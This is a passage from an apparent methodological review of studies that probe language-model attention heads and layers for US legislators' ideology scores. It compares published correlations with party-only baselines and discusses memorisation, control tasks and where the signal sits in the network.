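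Because members were so loyal to their parties in 2019, their positions within a party depend on a few defections and on votes that cross party lines. The score is therefore much stronger evidence of the distance between parties than of members' order within a party.

### What party alone would score

The party-only benchmark is the accuracy of a predictor that uses only each legislator's party. None of the probing studies of Congress reports it, but it follows from the definition of Spearman correlation.

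Rank the legislators from most liberal to most conservative and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the share of Democrats. If the parties don't overlap, the Democrats fill the ranks from 0 to *p*, with an average of p/2. The Republicans fill the ranks from *p* to 1, with an average of (1 + p)/2. These averages are always 1/2 apart, so the variance between the parties is p(1 − p)/4. The variance of all the ranks is 1/12. Party therefore accounts for a share of

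(p(1 − p)/4) / (1/12) = 3p(1 − p)

of the variation in rank, which is three quarters when the parties are equal in size.

Spearman correlation is ordinary correlation computed on ranks, with tied members sharing their average rank. A bare party label ties all the Democrats with one another and all the Republicans with one another. Its correlation with the true ranks is the square root of the share above:

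√(3p(1 − p)) = 0.866 for equal parties.

A probe gives practically every lawmaker a different number, so it has no ties. Suppose it places every Democrat to the left of every Republican but orders the members of each party at random. Its ranks have the full variance of 1/12, but only the party averages vary together with the truth. The correlation is then

3p(1 − p) = 0.75 for equal parties.

The bare label does better because it makes no guesses within a party, and random guesses lower a correlation.

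Neither benchmark depends much on the exact party shares. In the 116th Congress, Democrats held the House and Republicans held the Senate, so the parties had close to equal numbers across the two chambers. At a 55–45 split, the two benchmarks would be 0.862 and 0.743.

### What the published correlations imply

A probe that separates the parties perfectly can beat 0.75 only by ordering members correctly within them. If ρ_D and ρ_R are its Spearman correlations among Democrats and among Republicans, the total is

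ρ = 3p(1 − p) + p³ρ_D + (1 − p)³ρ_R.

When the parties are the same size, this becomes 0.75 plus a quarter of the average within-party correlation. A probe that separated the parties but ranked the members of each in exactly reverse order would still score 0.50.

The last column of the table gives within-party correlations inferred from the published totals. The researchers did not measure these values, which hold only if the parties are equal in size and the probe separates them perfectly.

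| Probe | Published total | Implied within-party correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, best head | 0.854 | 0.42 |
| Mistral, best head | 0.846 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna, best head | 0.861 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2, 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, 32 heads | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna, 32 heads | 0.885 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1, best head (Nourji) | 0.881 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5, best head (Nourji) | 0.833 | 0.33 |

The three best heads that Kim and colleagues found all score below 0.866, the correlation that party labels alone would give. If the best Llama-2 head separates the parties perfectly, replacing each of its predictions with "Democrat" or "Republican" would raise the correlation from 0.854 to 0.866. The finer predictions improve on party labels only when the within-party correlation exceeds 0.46.

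If ranks within a party behave roughly like draws from a normal distribution, a probe with a within-party correlation of 0.42 orders two random members of the same party correctly about 64 percent of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.54 does so about 69 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. These probes would contain real information about who is more liberal within a party, but much less than a headline figure of 0.85 suggests.

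The scores used as labels also limit how high a within-party correlation can go. A member with an odd score, such as Ilhan Omar, barely affects the correlation across all members but affects the correlation among Democrats more.

### When some members land on the wrong side

The within-party figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parties are perfectly separated, which can't be confirmed from the published totals. If the best Llama-2 head places 5 percent of each party's members at random positions among the other party's members, the contribution from party falls from 0.75 to 0.675, and the order within parties has to contribute 0.075 more to reach the same total.

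The within-party correlation needed to give a total of 0.854 depends on how many members the probe placed on the other party's side, and which ones. If there were none, it is 0.42. If they were a random 5 percent, it would have to be about 0.68. If they were the most moderate 5 percent, it would have to be only about 0.55, because moving a moderate like Susan Collins towards the Democrats is partly correct. The total is therefore compatible with either a fairly crude or a fairly good ordering within each party.

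A separate measure of how well the probe distinguishes the parties would narrow this down. Nourji also evaluates the best heads by sign accuracy, the share of legislators whose predicted score falls on the correct side of zero. In the 116th Congress, that is almost the same as the share whose party the probe gets right. A direct calculation of the within-party correlation would still be needed, and it requires only the predictions and party labels that any such study already has.

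### The same comparison for R-squared

For R-squared, the natural party-only predictor gives every legislator their party's average score. Let *D* be the distance between the two averages and s² the average variance within a party. Then

R² = p(1 − p)D² / (p(1 − p)D² + s²).

With equal parties and D = 0.89, this is 0.198 / (0.198 + s²).

The code published in *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) for computing party averages downloads every member's score, so one more line would compute *s* exactly. The scores already mentioned give a rough value. Elizabeth Warren at −0.74 and Joe Manchin at −0.05 are near the ends of the Democratic party, and Collins at 0.12 and Ralph Norman at 0.85 are near the ends of the Republican party. If members were spread evenly between those ends, *s* would be about 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, it would be 0.12 or 0.13, because the extremes of about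 275 draws from a normal distribution are typically about 5.7 standard deviations apart. The bell curve is more plausible, although a few members lie beyond Norman.

The next table shows how the party-only predictor performs on the original scores and on the two transformed versions that Kim and colleagues used as checks. The calculation assumes two parties of equal size, with bell-shaped score distributions centered on −0.38 and 0.51.

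| Spread within each party (*s*) | Original score | Cubed score | sin(10y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| *Probes of Kim and colleagues* | *0.82–0.83* | *0.60–0.63* | *0.26–0.30* |

On the original scores, guessing each politician's party average would be at least as accurate as using the probes at every spread in the table. The guess would typically be off by 0.12 to 0.15, while an R-squared of 0.82 means a typical error of about 0.20. That error is larger than the distance between Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (−0.33) and the moderate Max Rose (−0.18).

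The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which has to recover party from the activations and estimate 128 weights from 276 people, while the party-only predictor is given everyone's correct party. Still, the comparison shows that an R-squared of 0.82 is not evidence that a probe has recovered distances within a party.

### What the cubed and sine scores test

Party averages predict the cubed scores less well than the original scores, with R-squared falling from 0.93 to 0.64 at a spread of 0.12. Cubing stretches the differences between a party's moderates and its most extreme members, so party accounts for less of the variation. The probes' lower R-squared on the cubed scores therefore does not by itself show that the activations follow the original scale rather than a distorted version of it.

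Under the same assumptions, a head that encoded every exact score linearly would reach about 0.8 on the cubes. The probes reach 0.60 to 0.63, which is closer to the party-only figure. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect from a probe that separates two clusters and loosely orders their members, and it is not enough to show whether the probe instead recovers a finely graded scale.

The sine is a weaker control than it looks because some of the party difference remains in it. How much that difference contributes to the probes' result depends on the spread. With a spread of 0.12, party averages alone would give an R-squared of 0.28, about what the probes achieved, but with a spread of 0.15 they would give less than half that.

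The sine also preserves much of the order among Democrats, but in reverse. Most of them score between −0.47 and −0.16, where sin(10y) falls steadily from 1 to −1. A probe that tracks ordinary ideology can predict a reversed scale by changing the sign of its weights. The order among Republicans is more mixed, because the curve falls until 0.47, near the middle of their party, and then rises. A reversed scale therefore matches the sine on the difference between the parties and the order of most Democrats, but not on the order of the more conservative half of Republicans.

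A better check would be to shuffle the scores separately within each party, so that each Democrat gets another Democrat's score and each Republican gets another Republican's. This preserves the two party clusters but scrambles the order within them. A probe fitted to the shuffled scores could still learn party, and should reach about 0.75 if it separates the parties perfectly. The difference in accuracy between probes fitted to the real and shuffled scores would measure what the probe gets from ideology beyond party. Unlike the formula, this comparison would not require the probe to separate the parties perfectly or the parties to be the same size.

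### Studies that make the comparison

No probing study of Congress appears to have published within-party correlations. Nourji lists party-controlled analyses among the checks still needed to claim that the heads represent ideology in the abstract.

Research that asks models for their opinion directly has gone further in measuring accuracy within each party. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, had ChatGPT compare senators two at a time and turned its answers into an ideology score for each. The scores' correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

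The overall figure is nearly uninformative. If it is an ordinary correlation and the senators' parties are spread like those in the earlier table, a party label alone would score between 0.91 and 0.98, and about 0.95 to 0.97 at the more plausible spreads of 0.12 to 0.15. The separate figures show that ChatGPT could also rank members within each party, and did so considerably better for Democrats. These results are not from a probe, so they don't show what a single head in Llama-2 contains. But they show that a language model can learn a good deal about positions within a party, and they are a useful target for probes.

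The clearest use of a party baseline is in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026). Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues asked language models to place 225 members of the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). The prompts included each member's party. The researchers compared the answers with positions they had estimated from 1,000 recorded votes, and also reported the result of assigning every member the average for their party or party bloc.

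| Method | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the overall average | 2.29 | – |
| Party average | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Party-bloc average | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the member's affiliations, three examples | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The models did worse than a table of party averages, so a correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it would look without the baselines. The party averages have an advantage, since they are calculated from the same vote-based scores the study uses for grading, while GPT-5 saw at most three examples. Leaving each member out of their own party's average would make the comparison fairer, especially for small parties.

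Party is also a stronger predictor when there are more parties. For any number of parties that don't overlap, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the correlation of a party label that puts them in the right order is

√(1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + …)).

A party label alone would have a correlation of 0.866 with ideological position if there were two equal parties, and 0.968 if there were four. A probe with a correlation of 0.9 would therefore be more accurate than the party label in Congress, but much less accurate than the label in a parliament with four equal blocs.

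Yuan and colleagues also plotted the errors by party and found that the models placed Social Democrats too far to the right and had trouble telling them apart. The overall correlation had hidden this. One member whose votes gave a score of 9.0 received 6.5 from GPT-5 and 7.1 from the version with extra information.

### Does it matter if the probe reads party?

Zhang accepts that DW-NOMINATE scores are strongly correlated with party but argues that this doesn't necessarily undermine the probe. If a direction fitted on politicians' names also works on political statements and images, the model probably represents party and ideology together, perhaps in a single direction.

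That is a reasonable argument, and party and ideology are hard to separate in today's Congress even in principle. But it supports only a direction running from Democratic to Republican, including whatever else differs between the parties, and doesn't show that the model places Manchin between Warren and Collins. Zhang's image tests have the same limitation. The text-based probe's scores for official portraits correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores, and imperfect separation of the parties could produce that correlation by itself.

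A low within-party correlation would not show that the model's activations lack information about differences within a party. Ridge regression minimises squared error, and the difference between the parties makes up around nine tenths of the variance in the scores, so the fitted weights mostly separate the parties. The activations could still order Democrats accurately along another direction that the probe largely ignores. To look for it, a researcher could subtract each party's average from its members' scores and fit a new probe to the differences.

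### What a study should report

A probing study of legislators should at least report the party-only benchmark next to the probe's accuracy, for both Spearman correlation and R-squared. It should compute the party averages from the training half, the same data used to fit the probe's weights. It should also state how it treats independents. Pew Research Center counted them with the party they caucused with, except for Justin Amash, who left the Republicans in mid-2019 and mostly caucused with neither party afterward.

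The study should also report how often the probe gets the party right, and the within-party correlation for Democrats and Republicans separately. With about 275 members per party and two-fold testing, each correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A correlation of 0.42 would be far above chance, but a difference of 0.05 between two models could easily be due to chance. Picking the head with the highest within-party correlation out of 1,024 would give a correlation of about 0.20 from noise alone, so the study has to choose the head on different lawmakers from the ones it uses for the final score.

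Older Congresses would be a harder test. Nourji probed three from 1999 to 2005 and got best-head correlations between 0.798 and 0.874, but the parties had almost completely separated by then. In the House of 1971–72, 144 Republicans were to the left of the most conservative Democrat, so a probe that detected only party would misplace many members. A high correlation there would be much better evidence that the activations track ideology, although a model may have little information about obscure members from that period.

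## Whether the probe reads a stored fact about a name

Even a probe that ranks legislators well within each party may only be recovering published DW-NOMINATE scores that Llama-2 memorised, a possibility Kim and colleagues raise.

### Four explanations for a high score

If the model has memorised the scores, it associates Ilhan Omar with −0.296 just as it associates France with Paris. The probe is then recovering a published table, and we learn little about politics from its accuracy.

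The model may instead have stored Omar's party or her reputation. Its training data contains far more news coverage of her as a left-winger than tables of roll-call scores.

Even if the model has never read about a politician, the name can also suggest their sex and ethnicity, which are related to party. About 130 members of the 116th Congress were women, and more than four in five of them were Democrats. A predictor using only each member's sex would reach a Spearman correlation of about 0.3, twice the best head's correlation on shuffled scores. Ethnicity would add to this, but both parties have so many men with English-sounding names that these cues alone are unlikely to produce a correlation near 0.85.

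The most interesting possibility is that the model represents politicians, newspapers and arguments along the same general left–right axis. A politician's name would then be one of many inputs that can move the activations along that axis.

The explanations make different predictions about where a probe fitted to members of Congress would place other cases.

| Explanation | Ilhan Omar | Members elected after the training cutoff | Invented names | An unnamed politician with stated views |
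|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised score | Moderate half of her party | No better than chance | No pattern | No pattern |
| Remembered party or reputation | Left edge, if the model has stored more than her party | Accurate for people already in the news | No pattern | No pattern |
| Cues in the name | Near people with similar names | As accurate as for older members | Follows sex and ethnicity | No pattern |
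| General left–right axis | Left edge | Accurate if the model has stored anything about their views | Near the middle | Follows the views |

These explanations are compatible. A model must have stored something about Elizabeth Warren to place her on any political axis, so evidence of recall is not evidence against a general axis. The relevant questions are whether the stored information is a single number or something richer, and whether the model represents it in the same way as other political content. Kim and colleagues address the worry about memorisation by applying their probes to essays and news outlets, which have no DW-NOMINATE scores to memorise.

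### Reversing the letters of a name

Nourji ran a name-only control, in which the prompt includes a politician's name but doesn't mention politics. The user asks the model to reverse the characters in, for example, "Elizabeth Warren" and to output only the reversed string. Nourji recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and fitted new probes to the real DW-NOMINATE scores of the 116th Congress. At that token the model has to produce the letter "n", which doesn't depend on Warren's politics.

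| Model | Political prompt | Letter reversal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.881 | 0.682 | 0.199 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.141 |

Most of the correlation remains when the name appears in a spelling exercise, so the probe works even when the model is not preparing to speak as a politician and the prompt does not mention politics. The name alone is enough to bring information related to ideology into the activations.

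That information could be only party. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders their members at random would score 0.75. Llama-2 scores 0.771, and choosing the best of 1,024 heads could explain the difference. The other two models score lower. A probe with no information about order within parties would match their scores if it put 4 or 5 percent of each party's members at random positions in the other party. With the political prompt, all three models score well above 0.75, which requires some information about order within parties. Perhaps the name alone elicits party and the political prompt adds differences within each party, but confirming this would require separate correlations for Democrats and Republicans.

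The drop has other possible causes. The reversal prompt leaves out the phrase "a politician in the United States", which would distinguish Adam Smith and Al Green, both House Democrats in the 116th Congress, from the economist and the soul singer with the same names. Adding the phrase to the reversal prompt would test this explanation. Attention heads may also bring less political information to the last token when the next letter doesn't depend on it, even if the information is still present at the name. Recording activations at the last token of the name would test this.

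Nourji also checked whether the same heads were most accurate under different prompts, by correlating the accuracies of all the heads in a model between prompts. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.99 between the 116th Congress and three earlier ones, but only 0.48 to 0.62 between the name-only control and the political prompts, which also included one for members of the European Parliament. The two kinds of prompt therefore share some of their best heads, but far from all.

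Nourji concludes that some of the signal probably comes from associations with the politician's identity, such as party or public reputation, and that this limits any claim to have found an abstract representation of ideology. That conclusion is sensible, but the control cannot distinguish between the four explanations, because a probe would achieve some accuracy from a bare name under all of them. A model with a general ideological axis might well place Warren on it whenever her name appears, whatever the task. A more informative test would apply the probe fitted on the political prompts to the reversal activations without refitting it. If the probe still ranked the members well, the same direction would encode the information in both tasks.

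### What control tasks can detect

Researchers who probe for grammar have long worried about memorisation, and they commonly check for it with control tasks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* randomly assigns each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and uses the same tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising them.

Selectivity is the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words.

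Shuffled scores serve as a similar control for Congress, and the best Llama-2 head has a selectivity of about 0.70 against them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this would also be true of a memorised score. Control tasks can reveal that the probe has memorised its labels, but not that the language model has. If Llama-2 had stored −0.74 with Warren's name, and likewise for everyone else, a probe would do well on the real scores and badly on the shuffled ones.

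Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several other comparisons, some of which are more useful here. One is to fit the same probe to a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about any politician, but names with different spellings still produce different activations. The probe's accuracy on members of Congress would therefore measure how well it can predict their positions from spelling alone, including some of the cues to sex and ethnicity. None of the probing studies of Congress appears to report this baseline.

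Belinkov also describes work with control datasets, in which every example has the same value of some property, so a model trained on them has no reason to learn it. Probes could sometimes predict the property from the model's activations anyway. Nourji's letter-reversal result is similar, because a probe can recover a politician's ideology even though it is useless for reversing the name. In both cases, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information for its task.

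*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the random labels themselves, because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task quite unlike real language. Shuffling real labels within groups avoids much of this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach to study which activations from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffle the labels among activations at the same position. Their probes still beat the shuffled versions by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1 and 0.263 in Qwen-2.5, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores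 1.

For members of Congress, party can serve as a proxy for ideological position. Shuffling scores among members of the same party, sex and ethnicity would control for party and the most obvious name cues. This still could not distinguish a memorised score from a reputation, because both vary between members.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The 2022 and 2024 elections brought in well over a hundred new members of Congress, who had no DW-NOMINATE scores at Llama-2's cutoff in September 2022. A researcher could fit the probe and choose the head on the 116th Congress, then apply the probe to these newcomers. If it ranked them well within each party, memorised scores could not be the reason. Their party and reputation could still be in the training text, because many had been candidates or state politicians before the cutoff. With about 65 newcomers per party, a within-party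 correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so only a fairly strong correlation would be convincing.

Returning members are no use for this test because their scores hardly change, so a model that recalls an old score could appear to predict the new one. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, illustrate the problem by comparing several models' ratings of democracy in 171 countries in 2023 with expert ratings from the V-Dem project. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings, even though that version of the V-Dem data came out after the model was trained. But every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year.

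If accuracy were much higher for famous members such as Elizabeth Warren than for little-known backbenchers, name cues could not be the main explanation, since they work equally well for everyone. The comparison is less helpful for telling whether the model has memorised members' scores or learned their reputations, because it would probably know both better for famous members. Voteview lists all members equally, but websites and news articles repeat famous members' scores more often.

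A researcher could put invented names into the political prompt and check whether the predicted scores depend on the sex or ethnicity that a name suggests. There is good reason to expect some effect. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), language models infer voters' ethnicity from their names, and they remain accurate for people who registered to vote after the models' training cutoff and for synthetic names that appear in no voter file. The models have evidently learned general associations between names and groups. If the probe's predictions varied much less for invented names than for real members, these associations could explain only a small part of its accuracy.

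**Party switchers.** Jeff Van Drew entered the 116th Congress as a Democrat and became a Republican before it ended. Kim and colleagues' template begins the reply with "In 2019". If the model has stored his switch, changing the year to 2021 should move the probe's prediction for him to the right. If the model has memorised only a single number for him, the prediction would not move. There are too few switchers to compute a meaningful correlation, but a researcher could compare each one with colleagues who stayed in the same party.

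The prompt could also give politicians false party labels, such as calling Warren a Republican. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) uses a design that could be copied. It shows each model the same 200 political statements with each of four Austrian party labels and with no label, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. In the experiment with human coders that inspired it, only the labels of the parties at the two extremes changed the ratings. For Congress, testing 552 names with a Democratic label, a Republican label and no label would take 1,656 prompts. If the labels moved the predictions by most of the 0.89 gap between the parties, the predictions would depend more on the prompt than on any stored fact about the person.

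Such a shift would not show that the probe detects only party, because a stated party is also good evidence of someone's views. A stronger test of a general axis would leave out both name and party and describe a politician only by positions, such as wanting to restrict abortion and cut taxes. The probe could not then rely on a memorised score or a reputation to place this person.

### Asking for a politician's position

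Asking a model directly is a simpler way to find out what it has stored. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to give every senator in the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017) a number on a left–right scale. The model scored the whole list in one answer, so it could score each senator relative to the others. They repeated the request with the names in different random orders, put the answers on a common scale and averaged them.

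The averages correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. Democrats' and Republicans' averages did not overlap. Bernie Sanders was furthest left by a wide margin, while Joe Manchin and Susan Collins were closest to zero. O'Hagan and Schein concede that this might not impress a reader, since the training text must often link senators' names directly to their beliefs, and repeating those links takes little synthesis.

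Wu and colleagues have better evidence of what ChatGPT uses to compare senators. Their prompts gave each senator's name, party and state, so the model did not have to recall party. Its answers differed from DW-NOMINATE in the ways one would expect if it relied on senators' reputations. It put Sanders at the far left, although protest votes pull his DW-NOMINATE score towards the centre. It also ranked Manchin to the right of Collins, although the two parties' DW-NOMINATE scores do not overlap.

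The differences were larger among Republicans. DW-NOMINATE ranked Chuck Grassley the 48th most conservative senator and Mitch McConnell the 38th, but ChatGPT's answers put them 8th and 2nd. A model reproducing memorised scores would not make these errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that the senators' public stances towards Donald Trump and his nominees explain such gaps.

Wu and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's scale with three others, based on roll calls (DW-NOMINATE), campaign donations and the judgments of political activists. With the other two held constant, ChatGPT's scale had a correlation of 0.62 with the activists' judgments, 0.44 with DW-NOMINATE and 0.30 with the donation scores. Reputation seems to matter most, though the published scores may still contribute, since ChatGPT could define these measures correctly when asked. They then built a separate scale of support for gun control.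 Even when they controlled for DW-NOMINATE, it helped predict which Republican senators voted for a gun bill in 2022, after the model's training data ended.

The same analysis would work on a probe without new activations. If Llama-2 has mainly stored politicians' reputations, a probe fitted to DW-NOMINATE should still tend to place Grassley and McConnell too far right and Sanders too far left. If the model has instead memorised the scores, the probe's errors should be unrelated to the activists' judgments.

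Researchers have since used pairwise questions where there are no roll-call votes from which to estimate positions. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) ranks US federal agencies by asking which of two is perceived to be more liberal. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated Di Leo and colleagues' study of European parties, in which a model is given only two party names and picks the more right-wing one. They ran all 347,801 pairs and compared the resulting scales with expert placements in eight election years.

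| Model | Average correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| JEV, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text | 0.877 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.844 |
| GPT-3.5, in the original study | 0.772 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.755 |

Language models can place parties well on a left–right scale from their names alone. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn, however, that the expert placements used as the benchmark were public before the newer models were trained, so these models may agree with the experts partly because they memorised the placements. Asking a model directly therefore has the same memorisation problem as probing it.

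### Comparing probes with the model's own answers

A probe may recover information that a model does not give in its answers. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill tested this on economic statistics in *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a Bank of England working paper. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number the model wrote next with an estimate from a ridge regression on its hidden state at the last token (the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream). For US counties, they tested the regression only on states left out of the fitting.

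The regression did better than the written answers on most statistics, with the largest advantage on less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers were at least as good. In tests on counties and companies, the regression's average advantage in Spearman correlation was about 0.16 for both the 8-billion-parameter model and one with 70 billion. A model trained to reason at length did not consistently eliminate this advantage, although it wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its ordinary counterpart.

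The model's written answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, which suggests that it recalled stored numbers. For other statistics, its answers clustered on a few values. The regression's estimates neither clustered nor reproduced exact values, so they looked more like educated guesses from general information about a place.

The same check would be easy for DW-NOMINATE. A researcher could ask Llama-2 for each member's score and count how many answers are right to two decimal places. Many correct answers would show that the model has memorised the table. If only a few were correct, memorisation would be less likely but still possible, because a model might store a number that it doesn't reliably write out.

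Buckmann and colleagues also tested a name-only prompt, containing just the place or company and the year. It worked as well as the full sentence for most company statistics but less well for regions. As with Nourji's control, the name supplied much of the relevant information, and the question often added more. They found little sign of one direction shared by all quantities. A model fitted to the other statistics in a dataset usually predicted a new statistic less accurately than the written answers did. Probes can therefore be accurate on each quantity even if each has a separate direction, which is a reason to test a supposed left–right axis on more than legislators.

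No study appears to have compared a probe's estimates of politicians' ideology scores with the same model's own answers. *The Amplifying Mirror*, a 2026 paper on a partisan direction inside a language model, comes closer but studies party rather than ideology scores. Published correlations are near 0.97 for asking a model directly and 0.83 to 0.89 for probing, but these figures can't be compared directly. The questions went to GPT-3.5 and covered only senators, who are better known than most House members, while the probes used much smaller models and covered all of Congress.

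A fair comparison would test the probe and the pairwise questions on Llama-2-7b-chat with the same 552 names and no party in the prompt. Asking about every pair would take 152,076 questions, fewer than Denney and DiGiuseppe asked about European parties. Some questions could be refused, since O'Hagan and Schein had difficulty getting GPT-3.5 to score every senator. The probe also has an advantage because it learns from 276 real scores, while the questions use none. Buckmann and colleagues found that 25 labelled examples were enough for their regression to be more accurate than the written answers on most statistics, so the comparison should also include probes fitted to small samples. If the probe still ordered members of the same party better than the answers did, Llama-2's activations would contain finer political distinctions than its answers do.

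## Which layers and attention heads carry the scores

In the three models that Kim and colleagues probed, the heads that best predict legislators' scores are mostly near the middle of the network. Many or most heads between about layer 10 and layer 20, out of 32 layers, predict the scores with a Spearman correlation of around 0.8. Those eleven layers contain 352 heads, so the information is spread across many heads. The table gives the ten most accurate heads in each model by layer (L) and head (H).

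| Rank | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L15 H18, 0.854 | L16 H3, 0.846 | L24 H8, 0.861 |
| 2 | L16 H11, 0.844 | L16 H1, 0.845 | L22 H13, 0.861 |
| 3 | L18 H4, 0.844 | L18 H7, 0.838 | L17 H20, 0.859 |
| 4 | L15 H2, 0.844 | L27 H17, 0.831 | L26 H5, 0.853 |
| 5 | L17 H20, 0.843 | L15 H3, 0.830 | L16 H11, 0.853 |
| 6 | L15 H9, 0.841 | L16 H9, 0.829 | L18 H14, 0.852 |
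| 7 | L26 H5, 0.840 | L15 H5, 0.827 | L23 H5, 0.851 |
| 8 | L16 H19, 0.839 | L14 H11, 0.827 | L20 H8, 0.850 |
| 9 | L14 H26, 0.839 | L22 H23, 0.826 | L29 H25, 0.850 |
| 10 | L16 H23, 0.837 | L11 H32, 0.826 | L14 H26, 0.849 |

Nine of Llama-2's ten best heads and seven of Mistral's are in layers 14 to 18. Vicuna's are more spread out, with five in layer 22 or later. But Vicuna's best head, in layer 24, scores only 0.002 higher than one in layer 17, which is far too small a difference to conclude that Vicuna represents ideology in later layers than the other two models.

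Four heads are in the top ten of both Llama-2 and Vicuna: L14 H26, L16 H11, L17 H20 and L26 H5. Two random sets of ten heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so the overlap suggests that these heads developed their role in pretraining and kept it through fine-tuning. Mistral was trained separately, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so its head numbers can't be compared with those of the other two models.

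A correlation of 0.8 is only a little above the 0.75 that a probe could reach from party alone, so the map of heads may mostly show which heads a probe can read party from. A map of within-party correlations could highlight different heads.

Nourji found the signal in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. The ranking of heads was nearly the same for Congresses up to 20 years apart, and similar for the European Parliament. Much of that agreement probably comes from the difference between strong and weak layers, so it is better evidence for which layers carry the signal than for which heads are in the top ten. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis on Gemma-2-2b, a smaller Google model, and again found the signal in the middle layers. They published a heatmap for Gemma but no correlations, so the replication supports the location of the signal more than its strength.

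### A party classifier at every layer

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) probed the residual stream instead of single heads, and used tweets instead of names. Sitting members of Congress posted the 190,491 tweets between September 2016 and February 2023. Tam ran them through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saved the last token's 4,096 activation values after every layer, and fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict the author's party. This many examples make it practical to probe the whole stream, though party labels are cruder than DW-NOMINATE scores.

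Tam measures accuracy by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two Democratic tweets score 0.6 and 0.1, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Layers | Cross-validated AUC |
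|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onward | 0.92–0.945 |

The AUC is highest at the deepest layer. At layer 18, where Tam ran most of the further experiments, it is 0.935. The paper's headline figure of 0.945 for that layer is not cross-validated. From layer 14 on, probes fitted to different parts of the data point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 or more (1 means identical directions).

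Tam concludes that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface cues in the wording. Probing the last token suggests another reason for the low scores at these layers. Many of the tweets end in a shortened web link, so the last token is often a fragment of a random address. The partisan words come earlier, and attention heads have to move information from them to the last token. A low AUC at layer 2 therefore shows only that little of this information has reached the last token, and the model may already have processed the partisan words at their own positions.

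Tam also asked the model directly which party each author belonged to, and it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam attributes part of the gap between this figure and the probe's AUC to tweets with no partisan content, such as Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus". If a share *q* of each party's tweets is uninformative and gets middling scores, and the probe classifies all the others perfectly, the AUC is 1 − q²/2 but the accuracy is only 1 − q/2. An AUC of 0.935 then corresponds to *q* = 0.36 and an accuracy of 82 percent. This is still well above 64.4 percent, but the probe had the advantage of being trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets.

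### Tweets by the same author in training and test

Some of the probe's success may come from recognising authors. Tam used five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each author's tweets in the same fold. The dataset's page on Hugging Face lists a username for every tweet, and the same names recur often. Even if 1,000 accounts had contributed, they would average 190 tweets each. With random folds, the probe would train on about 150 of an average account's tweets and then be tested on the rest.

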